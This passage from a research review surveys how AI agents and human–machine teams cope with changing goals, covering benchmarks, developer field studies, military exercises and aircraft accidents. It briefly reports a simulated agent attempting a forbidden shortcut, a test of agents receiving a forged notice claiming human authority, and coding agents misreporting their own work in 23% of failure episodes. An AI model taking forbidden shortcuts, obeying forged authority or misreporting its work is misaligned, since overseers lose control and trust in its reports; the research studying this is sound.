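The experiment also lacks a run in which the agent had the final goal from the start. Opus failed 45% of the tasks with an addition, but it might have failed many of them in such a run too. InterruptBench therefore measures how much agents gain from hearing about a change, but not how much they lose because the change came late.

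When the user added to the goal, the average number of actions hardly changed, ranging from one fewer for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. The amount of generated text changed more. Haiku produced about 1,700 extra tokens (short pieces of words) per task, on top of 3,900, while Qwen3 produced only 38 extra. The extra text was mostly wasted, because for most models the increase was largest on tasks the agent failed both with and without the update. Retractions shortened the work. Opus took 12 actions on average instead of 20, presumably because it could stop trying to meet a condition that no longer applied.

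In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, an attraction in the same city. The agent then needed to update the map's "From" box and calculate both routes again. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the box, and the agent reported times for the wrong journey.

Zou and colleagues report that stronger models cope well with late updates while weaker ones do worse. Opus scored 47% when the update came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through, which fits this claim. The evidence on weaker models is unreliable because the paper's table gives Haiku and DeepSeek identical scores on all five websites at three of the four update points, which looks like a copying error.

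When the researchers split the missing information into several updates, Opus succeeded on 21% of tasks after one update and 42% after three. Each update supplied something the agent needed, so an agent that had received only one was still missing part of the goal. The increase therefore does not mean that agents find frequent changes easier.

### Separating changes from length

Unlike InterruptBench, IntentFlux compares models' performance with and without changes to the goal. Eight models attempted the same 125 tasks, which included programming, arithmetic, database queries and summaries. In the "clean" version, the model received the final goal in a single message. In the other versions, it had to work out the goal from a conversation with increasing numbers of replaced and withdrawn requirements. The table shows how often each model got full marks.

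| Model | Clean | Few changes | More changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 24% | 23% |

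The scores for goals given directly look mediocre only because 42 of the tasks require summaries or descriptions of tables, for which full marks are almost impossible to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on those tasks. Of the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 when it received the goal directly and 33 after the most changes.

Conversations with more goal changes are also longer, and models may lose track of long conversations. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete final goal in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had the same number of turns as the ones with changes. The model's average score, including partial credit, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with the added confirmations and 0.469 with the goal changes. Extra turns therefore account for 0.044 of the loss, and the other 0.265 comes from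 something else about the conversations with changes.

Stale information may not explain the extra loss in the changing conversations, because the user also revealed the goal bit by bit in those, but stated it all at the start in the uneventful ones. In arithmetic, unlike in the average, the changes added nothing to the loss. The model scored 0.667 in both kinds of conversation, against 0.952 with a single message, because it committed to an answer too early.

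Agents sometimes failed for reasons other than obeying an old requirement. Zhang and colleagues read the conversations and found that agents often did leave a deleted requirement out of the final answer. In tasks that involved calling a software function, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. For example, a traveller might change the date of her outward flight, and the agent would change the date of her return flight instead.

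### Which changes are hardest

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested each kind of change separately in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Their simulated user could reveal a detail, revise a detail, or switch to a related task that reused some earlier details, such as moving from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Nine models attempted tasks from four existing benchmarks. The table shows how often GPT 5.5 succeeded when each kind of change happened twice.

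| What happened in the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed later | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details revised | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revisions lowered performance only slightly. Switching tasks lowered it more, at least in arithmetic and database queries, where the model had to discard one question but keep some of its details. Tack and colleagues call switching consistently the hardest change, but in web search GPT 5.5's performance fell most when details arrived late. The software results come from 50 tasks, so each task counts for two percentage points, and the apparent gain from revisions there is probably due to chance.

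Part of the trouble seems to be recognising a switch. At the end of each turn in the arithmetic conversations, the researchers separately asked GPT 5.1, an older model, what the user now wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Models also did worse when further details followed a switch than when the conversation ended right after it, so they seem to have trouble combining what they kept from before the switch with what came later.

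GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell from respectable scores in software repair to zero once the conversation included changes. These drops are among the largest in the results, but they don't really measure how well agents track the user's goal. Tack and colleagues had limited most agents to 100 tool calls per turn, and several, including GPT 5.1, used them all, mostly to search and read files. An agent that runs out of calls this way may still have correctly identified what the user wants.

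Revisions reduced GPT 5.5's performance very little here, but they cut the successes of the models in IntentFlux by more than half. Differences between the tests could explain this. Tack's revisions came one at a time, with an opening phrase that signalled the change, and users never withdrew a condition. In IntentFlux, changes to different requirements were interleaved, and users introduced some conditions that they later dropped. Recent models can probably handle an isolated, clearly marked correction easily, but not several overlapping ones.

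### Why a summary can keep an old goal

Agents on long tasks often compress the conversation because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. In IntentFlux, compression made little difference, even though it clears out old material. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 with the full conversation, 0.354 with a tool that keeps a running summary, and 0.392 with another that compacts the history in two stages.

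A summary can preserve a stale goal because the program that writes it decides what is worth keeping, which is a different matter from what is still true. It may record both the old value and the new one and leave the model to choose. It can also keep conclusions that the agent drew from the old goal. Suppose that, while the user still wanted sales for 2024, the agent chose a table called "orders_2024" and found that March was the best month. After the change, its summary might read:

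*The user wants sales in Brooklyn for 2025. Use the table orders_2024. March was the best month.*

The goal is correct and nothing in the summary is openly contradictory, but the last two sentences depend on a year that the user has replaced. Deleting the old year from the notes would not remove those sentences.

Zhang and colleagues designed a program called StateForge to deal with this. After each message from the user, a language model updates a list of the requirements that are still active. The list separates what the user said from what the agent concluded, so that removing a requirement also removes the conclusions drawn from it. StateForge places the list just before the user's latest message, and a final check makes sure the answer has the right format.

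| What Qwen3.5-122B had to work with | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final goal alone, in one message | 0.778 |
| Full conversation and the true final goal | 0.549 |
| Full conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Full conversation | 0.367 |

The list recovered about a quarter of the loss. Perfect tracking would have recovered somewhat less than half, since the model scored only 0.549 even when the researchers gave it the true final goal. The old conversation was still in its context, and something in it continued to cause errors. Tack and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind. When they restated the exact current goal at every turn, GPT 5.5's success rate on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message.

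The list itself may not have produced StateForge's gain. In a rerun, Zhang and colleagues compared the full program with plain recaps of the conversation that used a similar amount of computing. One recap scored 0.441 and the full program 0.428, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain may come from restating the current goal, in any form, just before the model answers.

A bad list can seriously hurt performance. When a very small model did the tracking, the score in the same rerun was only 0.156. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one more than ten times larger, and training considerably improved the smallest one. A developer could therefore add tracking without running a second large model, but would have to check the tracker's accuracy first.

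The user can also restate the goal. In a further experiment, the agent used tools in simulated delivery, shopping and travel services. It scored 0.697 when it received the final goal directly, 0.594 when it had to piece the goal together from the conversation, and 0.720 when the simulated user repeated the whole final goal at the end. The gain was in partial credit, since the agent fully completed 19% of the tasks in all three cases. Still, a user who has changed her mind several times would do well to write out the complete current request before the agent acts.

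### Newer models

All the models in InterruptBench and many of those in the other tests have successors. *DynaRev*, by a different group (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), has the most recent results. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 181 web tasks.

In InterruptBench, the user interrupts at a fixed fraction of the agent's run, so one agent may already have the search results while another is still filling in the form. DynaRev instead delivers the update at a stage that every successful run has to reach, such as seeing the first list of flights. Some of DynaRev's goal changes are conditional. For example, a user who asked for daytime flights might say that an overnight flight is acceptable if flying by day costs over $150 more, so the agent has to read the prices to find out which goal applies.

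| Model | Tasks with every requirement met | Average share of requirements met | Average actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 70% | 43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5% | 74% | 33 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 60% | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68% | 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2% | 60% | 25 |

None of the five models fully satisfied even half of the requests. They reacted similarly right after a change, adjusting suitably within the next few actions after 67% to 69% of the revisions. The differences between models must therefore come largely from the rest of the task.

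These scores do not show that current models have trouble with goal changes specifically. The tasks are already hard, with seven requirements on average, and delivering requirements during the task rather than at the start had mixed effects. An agent that never reached the stage that triggers a revision also lost marks for a requirement it had not received. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the highest rate of full success, also helped to build the tasks, decided when to deliver the revisions and judged the answers. A model may well favour answers based on its own interpretation of a request.

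DynaRev found that rewriting the agent's instructions after a revision, while leaving the browser as it was, improved both results and efficiency. Resetting the browser made results worse. IntentFlux suggests that old conversation hinders the agent, but starting afresh after every change would also discard the pages it has found and the forms it has filled in. It seems better to replace the instructions and keep the work that still applies.

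### Agents that pass a change to other agents

When several agents work together, a change has to reach all of them. Using the simulated water network described earlier, Kim and colleagues showed that the final result is not enough to tell why a team failed to adapt. They constructed three runs that look the same in a summary: no required task was finished, and one agent acknowledged the new objective. In the first run, an agent continued the old work after receiving notice of the change. In the second, the agent doing the old work had not been told of the change. In the third, an agent tried to take a forbidden shortcut and the simulator blocked it. These failures need different fixes, and only a record of what each agent knew at each step can distinguish them.

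They also had a small language model with 4 billion parameters control all three agents. It could acknowledge a notice, adopt a new objective or pass a notice on whenever it was told to do only one of these. When told to do all three in order, it acknowledged the notice three times and never reached the other two steps. The model also failed every run in which the objective stayed the same, so its failures after a change are weak evidence about the effect of changing goals.

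An agent in a more capable set-up, with extra software to keep the model on track, made a subtler mistake. It adopted the new objective and told one teammate, but started its own work before telling the other. Kim and colleagues added a rule that the agent must notify everyone before starting its own work. In four new settings, the agent succeeded every time with this rule, once without it, and never with a general reminder to coordinate instead. The test used two scripted teammates and only four settings, but the rule is simple enough to use elsewhere.

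A team that readily accepts new objectives is also easier to mislead. In six settings, scripted agents received a forged notice claiming human authority. Agents that trusted every notice failed in all six, while those that checked for authorisation completed all six. The simulator labelled each notice as genuine or not, so the agents did not have to detect the forgery.

### Interruptions that change nothing

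People often interrupt a voice agent without changing their goal. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests what voice agents say after an interruption, using 45 synthetic customer-service conversations with 428 interruptions of six kinds, including corrections, changes of topic, and fillers such as "mm-hm". After a correction, the agent should accept the new detail and return to the step it had reached. After a filler, it should finish its sentence.

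The 27 model configurations handled cooperative remarks and changes of topic fairly well, but many handled fillers such as "mm-hm" badly. After a filler, OpenAI's GPT models continued correctly only 7% to 31% of the time. Google's newer Gemini 3 models scored similarly, at 13% to 32%, while the older Gemini 2.5 models scored 62% to 68%. Some agents restarted their explanation or jumped to another step, as if the filler had been a new instruction. This error is the opposite of following a stale goal, and it resembles the false alarms of a filter that infers a goal switch too readily from someone's movements.

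Salimi and colleagues scored separately whether the reply moved the task forward and whether it recovered properly from the interruption. GPT Realtime 2 did best at moving the task forward, beating a reference model's reply 73% of the time, but met all the recovery criteria in only 62% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, did best on recovery at 70%. In one example of poor recovery, an agent accepted a corrected email address but then did not send the summary it had been about to send.

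Moving the task forward also became harder as conversations went on. On average, each additional user message multiplied the odds of beating the reference reply by about 0.97, so an even chance would fall to about 43% after ten more messages. The test covers only the wording of the next reply, not its timing or tone, and doesn't measure whether the agent recovers later in the conversation.

### Users who do not announce the change

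In nearly all these tests, the user tells the agent about every change. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, list eight earlier benchmarks with changing goals, including InterruptBench, and note that the user announces the change in all of them. In their own benchmark, Drift-Bench++, simulated users change their minds without fully saying so. An agent's question can also prompt a change. For example, a traveller who is asked whether she minds a stopover might realise for the first time that she does, and the agent may have to ask again to find out what she now wants.

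Each user starts with a limited amount of patience. Every question uses some of it, and a wrong proposal uses more. When too little is left, the agent can no longer ask and has to act on what it knows. For example, if a user starts with 10 points of patience and each question uses 2, an agent that asks five questions must then get the answer right without further help. Better interaction consistently improved the results, but agents still did far worse than they did with complete information about what the user wanted.

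Even these simulated users are more orderly than real ones. Each new goal comes from a prepared set, and the researchers have checked that every goal in it is achievable, so an agent that asks the right questions can always find a correct answer. Real users may want two things that conflict, or may not have decided what they want. A check of 100 messages in IntentFlux found that 96% faithfully expressed the scripted change. This is good evidence that the simulated users followed their script, but it doesn't show that real people talk that way.

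Zhang and colleagues also examined sessions on a working agent platform and reported that unclear requests and shifting goals were common and affected the results.

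## Field studies of teams working with AI

A real team's objective, unlike a benchmark's, may change in a conversation that nobody records, and two people can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what it is. Researchers have begun to study this in people who use AI agents for their own projects. They have learned a good deal about what goes wrong but less about why, because they mostly observed existing habits without comparing alternatives.

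### Three teams and their written goals

The most detailed study of whole teams is Microsoft Research's *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026). It examined three settings in which people and agents shared a project over several months, often working at different times.

| Setting | People | Period in 2026 | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific team working with large biological datasets | Four, in technical, scientific and computational roles | March to June | Two group interviews, four individual interviews, five observed working sessions, selected chats with the Copilot assistant |
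| Machine-learning research team | Seven, in research and management roles | February to June | A workshop, seven individual interviews, a follow-up survey |
| The "Assembly", a shared repository | The researchers themselves | March to October | Their own reflections, transcripts of meetings, the repository's version history |

The scientific team kept its notes, data definitions and earlier studies in a repository that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. The answers went into a specification, a text file that set out the study's research questions, constraints, terms and decisions, and agents then wrote code from it. Members often worked through the questions together, and once three of them gave three different answers to the same question. The agent exposed this disagreement, which it had not detected, by asking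 for an explicit answer before the work began. Until then, each member could assume that the others agreed.

In these sessions, one person typed while the others talked, and the prompt and specification given to the agent often left out the objections and side decisions that had brought the team to agreement. When work passed between specialists, a colleague from another discipline could see what the agent's code did but not always why the team had wanted it. The repository didn't highlight changes, and members didn't always check for them.

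Members said they left the question sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood. Lindley and colleagues did not measure this or study a similar team that worked without the questions. Their observations show that such questions can expose a hidden disagreement, but not how often they do or whether the analyses improved.

The machine-learning team relied on meetings. It set objectives every quarter, planned and reviewed its work every two weeks, and met weekly in smaller groups. Members described times between meetings when everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but had come to understand its priorities, success criteria or next steps differently. Since nobody openly disagreed, nothing prompted them to check, and the difference often went unnoticed until the next meeting. The team's slides recorded its decisions but rarely the reasons for them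 or the alternatives it had rejected.

Members thought agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. That is plausible even if agents don't cause any misunderstandings. Suppose a misunderstanding is equally likely to start at any time between two weekly meetings, and the next meeting always exposes it. It would then last three and a half days on average, and a team that works twice as fast would build twice as much on it. But the evidence is the members' own account, and nobody measured how much their interpretations drifted with and without agents.

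In the Assembly, agents consulted the written goals and specifications first. These files often stayed the same while the researchers' intentions changed in meetings or as individuals worked with agents. The repository also held the meeting transcripts, but there were 186 of them, and individuals' conversations with agents did not enter the shared record. An agent could therefore faithfully follow a goal the team no longer held. Lindley and colleagues call the recorded intent "stale, fragmented, and even plural", and were most struck that nobody repaired it.

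This is harder to fix than the drone's outdated goal in the valley, where the coordinator announced a definite change and someone only had to enter it. In the Assembly there was often no announcement, and perhaps no single moment when the goal changed. A version history is little help because it records only edits to the goal file, so it misses any change in the goal that nobody entered.

The Assembly is also the weakest evidence of the three cases, because the researchers built, used and assessed it themselves, partly through reflections that agents helped them produce. They knew the work well enough to notice small shifts of intent that an outsider would miss, but they may also have been quicker to notice things that fitted the theory they were developing.

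### When a written goal is still current

From these cases and earlier theory, Lindley and colleagues developed a framework for what they call coordination continuity, the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work progresses. It has three elements:

- *Representations* are lasting records of the work, such as goals, plans, and roles with their capabilities and authority.
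- *Coordination properties* describe the present status of a representation. A goal may be current or historical, upheld or superseded, accepted or opposed.
- *Interaction mechanisms* are the exchanges that reveal this status or change it, such as asking for clarification, checking evidence, or recording why the team made a decision.

The main example is a meeting with an engineering stakeholder. The team wrote a goal file for the meeting, used one agent to turn it into a specification, and had another generate a presentation from the specification. The goal was current when the agents used it. As people revised the presentation, they could uphold or supersede the goal without editing the file. After the meeting, the goal was likely to become historical, but the file still contained the same words, so an agent that found it a month later would have no sign that the goal no longer applied.

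The status of a record also depends on who is using it and for what. One team member may consider evidence verified while another does not, and both may have good reasons. Lindley and colleagues therefore don't want software to automatically attach fixed labels such as "current" to files. But an agent needs some basis for deciding whether to act. One compromise would be to store who last confirmed a goal, when, and for what purpose, so the agent can ask again if much has happened since.

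The framework adds a cycle in which people and agents build enough common ground to start, act in ways that change the situation, drift apart in how they interpret it, and rebuild common ground for the next step. Some drift is useful, as long as members' actions remain compatible. Lindley and colleagues recommend rebuilding at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Handing work to someone else is one such moment. In the valley, another comes when the drone reaches the end of a line and is about to turn away from the woman.

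Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested the framework prospectively. They developed it from the three cases, so those cases cannot confirm it. They also concede that it is hard to judge when drift has become harmful. This is a serious gap, because researchers could describe almost any failure afterwards as drift before a consequential moment. A fair test would define those moments in advance, for example as every handoff and every irreversible action. Some teams would confirm their goals at those moments, and others would do so equally often but at arbitrary times. The researchers would then count how often each group acted on a superseded goal.

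### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers were among the first to delegate long tasks to agents, and several groups have studied how they supervise them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They describe four forms of oversight:

- *a priori control*, in which the developer sets permissions and standing instructions before delegating a task;
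- *co-planning*, in which the developer and the agent work out goals and a plan together;
- *real-time monitoring*, in which the developer watches the agent and intervenes if necessary;
- *post hoc review*, in which the developer checks and corrects the result.

Developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When developers did suspect trouble during a run, they were often reacting to an indirect sign, such as an unusually long running time. Two of them described correcting an agent mid-task as inefficient or unreliable, and one said they had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting may waste useful work, as the DynaRev results suggested for web tasks.

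Shared plans also did not always last. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere. During review, several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, which carries the same risk as trusting the drone's status display.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, so the division into stages partly reflects those questions.

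Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers use their usual agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The study started from an older model by Thomas Sheridan, who studied the supervision of autopilots and industrial robots. In his model, the supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Park and colleagues ended up with seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions.

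People now teach the machine after reviewing its work instead of before it starts. Developers therefore often tell an agent what they want only after seeing an unwanted result. Park and colleagues applied the model to Reddit discussions and found that keeping the agent in line with the developer's intent took effort at several stages. Developers coped by planning more carefully, delegating some supervision to other agents, and saving guidance they would otherwise have to repeat. Saved guidance can go out of date, as the Assembly's goal files did.

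Each developer in the study had to bring a task with a clearly defined goal achievable in about 40 minutes, so there was little opportunity to observe a change of objective.

Developers' preferences fit the idea of checking at consequential moments. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom a coding agent has, eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Nine named outdated or incorrect context as a leading concern. The survey did not test whether check-ins at milestones catch more errors.

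### How often people redirect an agent

Logs of real sessions are a better guide to how often something happens than people's recollections. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes an analysis of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with various agents from more than 700 public software repositories whose developers had agreed to share them. Both studies used language models to classify what happened in the sessions.

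| What the researchers counted | Source | How often |
|---|---|---|
| User interrupts the agent while it works | Anthropic | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| User interrupts the agent while it works | Baumann and colleagues | 4.5% of turns |
| User objects after the agent has finished a turn | Baumann and colleagues | About 46% of turns |
| User redirects the goal during a session | Baumann and colleagues | 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, 8.0% of others |
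| User interrupts in order to change the requirements | Anthropic | 5% of interruptions |

People often correct agents, but most corrections do not seem to involve a new goal. People most commonly interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or correct a mistake (32%). In one SWE-chat session, a user asked for a change to a documentation file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word.

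If people interrupt 5% to 9% of turns and 5% of those interruptions bring new requirements, people interrupt with new requirements roughly once in every 220 to 400 turns. Objectives probably change much more often than that, because a user can also wait for the agent to finish and then ask for something different, which would not count as an interruption.

People often step in just after an agent has finished planning. In SWE-chat, the command that ends an agent's planning stage made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This is a good time to redirect an agent, because the user has just seen what it intends to do and the agent has not yet changed any code.

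Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often but approve fewer actions individually. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have used it about 750 times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however they supervise it.

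The two sources differ on how often agents ask for guidance. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, at least on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, slightly less often than people interrupted it. The two groups studied different users and may have counted questions differently. An independent count is useful because Anthropic makes Claude Code and used Claude to classify its behaviour.

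Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied failures in 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of which came from an earlier version of SWE-chat. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a mismatch with the agent. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes, misread the request in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%. An episode could belong to more than one category.

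Tang and colleagues attributed only 4% of episodes to an agent losing earlier context, such as returning to a visual style the developer had already replaced. This is the closest category to following a stale goal, but it probably misses many cases. The classification has no category for changed objectives, so some stale goals may have been counted as instructions an agent failed to follow (36%) or as cases with no clear cause (27%). The model's labels for causes matched those of human experts 72% of the time.

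In the 1,504 episodes where the log showed a resolution, agents fixed the problem after the developer objected 91% of the time and without an objection 3% of the time. These figures probably understate how well agents correct themselves, because the data included an episode only if the developer objected at some point, which left out most errors that agents caught early.

So the logs also cannot show the kind of drift the machine-learning team described. A developer who doesn't realise that an agent is following an old goal has no reason to object, and the session looks successful.

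### Faster plans in the Air Force exercises

Military planners also need machines to follow an intention that may change. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third, held in Las Vegas, six teams from industry and one from an Air Force unit worked with American, Canadian and British operators to test software that proposes courses of action, which are sequences of steps intended to carry out a commander's intent. For example, the software might suggest several routes for a bomber, each needing different refuelling and protection.

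An article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, gives the Air Force's initial results. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce them in under a minute, and the best systems reached 97%.

These are the service's own figures, and the colonel who presented them leads the development of such capabilities. The article does not explain who judged the plans, by what criteria, or how many there were. It also compares the best software with typical human performance. Even if the figures are right, they don't measure how well people planned with the software's help.

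A team can also produce valid plans quickly without a shared understanding of its goal. Suppose a commander decides that protecting the refuelling aircraft now matters more than hitting a target. A plan for the strike may still be tactically valid, but it no longer serves her intent, and fast software could produce a dozen more before anyone noticed. The article reports no test of whether operators and software were working from the same objective.

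It does report that operators came to trust the software more. One lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but found some of its proposals to be "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her remarks suggest that the software was useful to her, but they do not establish that she knew which objectives it was using. Trust can also rise while a team underperforms, as it did in the virtual spacecraft experiment.

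The exercise could have tested this with little extra work. The organisers already introduced bad weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. They could have announced a new priority in the same way, then asked the operators which existing plans still served it and compared their answers with the software's.

### Obstacles to using AI in Army units

RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command, considers the difficulties the Army may face in pairing soldiers with AI. One is that close-knit units take a long time to form. In the best small units, soldiers can recognise one another in the dark by their outline and walk, and the best staffs gradually learn their commander's style and needs. RAND expects the Army to learn from civilian experience but thinks it will have to adapt those lessons substantially.

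This kind of familiarity is a shared mental model that people build by working together, and a newly installed AI system lacks it. A staff officer might know from experience that a commander who asks for "options" wants two, with the risks listed first. Someone would have to write that down for the software, or the software would have to learn it from the commander's decisions.

Either way, the information the software has stored could become outdated when a new commander takes over. The officers would meet him and start adjusting, while the software might keep ranking plans by his predecessor's preferences. The Army would therefore have to make someone responsible for reviewing that information whenever the command changes. The Assembly's researchers had trouble keeping such records current even in a small team that had designed the system for itself.

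## Accidents and incidents in which people and machines pursued different aims

Planning software that keeps following a departed commander's preferences may do harm that nobody traces back to it. Aircraft accidents are better documented, with second-by-second data on the controls and a recording of the crew's voices. Investigators can therefore often establish what the crew wanted, what the machine was doing and what each could detect of the other.

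Such cases can show that a failure is possible and serious, but not how often it happens. Suppose pilots misread their automation on one flight in 1,000 and fail to recover from one misreading in 10,000, which results in one crash in every 10 million flights. The crash rate would be the same if they misread it on one flight in 100 and failed to recover from one misreading in 100,000. Someone reading only accident reports could not distinguish these situations, because the reports leave out flights that landed safely.

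### Nagoya: landing against a go-around

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was approaching Nagoya in good visibility with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the "go lever", which sits just below the thrust lever's knob. The go lever commands a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The table gives the sequence of events from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

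| Seconds after the lever | Crew | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the lever | Switches to go-around mode and adds thrust |
| 5 | Captain tells him he has triggered it | Rises above the landing path and levels off |
| 13 | One of them engages both autopilots, while the first officer pushes the nose down | Autopilots start in go-around mode |
| 15–32 | First officer keeps pushing, on the captain's orders | Autopilots move the tail's stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit |
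| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | Stabiliser stays where it is |
| 52 | Crew continue the approach | A system that protects against stalling adds full thrust, which lifts the nose further |
| 58 | Captain takes over and pushes fully forward | Begins to climb |
| 66 | Captain decides to go around after all | Climbs steeply, then stalls |
| 100 | | Hits the ground |

The accident killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

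The captain saw the wrong mode on the display almost at once and mentioned it twice more, so the crew knew that the automation had a different goal, but they failed to change the mode. To leave go-around mode, they had to select a new mode for steering and another for climb or descent. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thinks they probably just pressed the button for landing mode, which had no effect by itself.

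The two pilots also had trouble understanding each other. When the captain said "disengage it", he probably meant the go-around mode, but he could have meant the automatic throttle. Nobody announced that the autopilots were on, and investigators could not determine which pilot had engaged them. As in the simulated water network, a problem was acknowledged but not fixed. The last time the captain pointed out the mode, the first officer answered "Yes, sir", but the mode stayed the same.

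Neither pilot seems to have noticed that the autopilots were tilting the stabiliser, the large surface on the tail. The control wheel moves the elevators, which are much smaller surfaces hinged to the stabiliser. At first the two effects cancelled out and the aircraft flew level, which hid the conflict. Two wheels and an indicator beside the pilots showed the stabiliser moving, but the cockpit was dark. An early design had included a warning sound, but when British regulators asked Airbus to reduce its excessive use during automatic landings, Airbus removed it for all flight under autopilot.

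The automation also received evidence of the crew's goal, since a pilot who pushes hard against an autopilot almost certainly wants the aircraft to do something else. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms of force would have disconnected the autopilots, but in go-around mode they stayed on and trimmed against the pilot's push.

Disconnecting the autopilots ended the conflict between goals but did not undo its effects. When the captain finally decided to go around, his goal matched the automation's goal of a minute earlier. By then the stabiliser and the thrust were pushing the nose up so strongly that an ordinary climb turned into a stall. People who cancel a machine's goal therefore also need to check what the machine has already done to pursue it.

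Crews of similar Airbus aircraft had pushed or pulled the controls against their autopilots in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode as well, above 400 feet, by pushing firmly on the control column. Because Airbus had not made the modification mandatory, China Airlines planned to install it when a flight computer next needed repair, and none needed repair before the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the conflict between the crew and the autopilot.

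Regulators in France, Japan, Taiwan and the United States made the modification compulsory, and China Airlines completed it by September 1994. Its pilots also had their proficiency rechecked. The commission recommended standard phrases for confirming mode changes, a clearer manual, and a warning that would actively alert pilots to the stabiliser. It doubted that training alone could prepare people to use rare functions under stress, so it wanted designers to allow for those limits. A modified aircraft could still get into the same state below 400 feet.

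### Mode awareness

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who ran the simulator study in which a change of runway deleted the altitude limits, investigated this kind of problem for much of the 1990s. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds. A *mode error* is doing what would be right in one mode when the machine is in another. *Mode awareness* means knowing which mode the machine is in and what it will do next.

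Sarter and Woods argued that mode awareness becomes harder to maintain as designers add modes, and harder still when a machine can change mode without a direct command, for example on reaching a set altitude. Pilots in their studies handled routine flying well enough. They had difficulty mostly in unusual situations with little time, when the automation did something they had not expected and could not explain.

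The captain at Nagoya had only part of this awareness. He could name the mode, but he did not know how to leave it or what it was doing to the stabiliser. In Endsley's terms, he perceived the right information but did not comprehend it or project its consequences. A larger or brighter mode display would not have helped him much.

The gap may come from training. Dekker (2023) examined the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam. The aircraft's left height sensor was faulty, and the pilots could reasonably have believed that this didn't matter as long as the right-hand flight computer was in control. But the left sensor was still supplying height readings to the automatic throttle, which pilots could not have learned from their training or manuals. Dekker calls the result an "automation surprise" that followed from a false mental model. More practice with the same manuals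 would presumably have made pilots more confident in this false belief.

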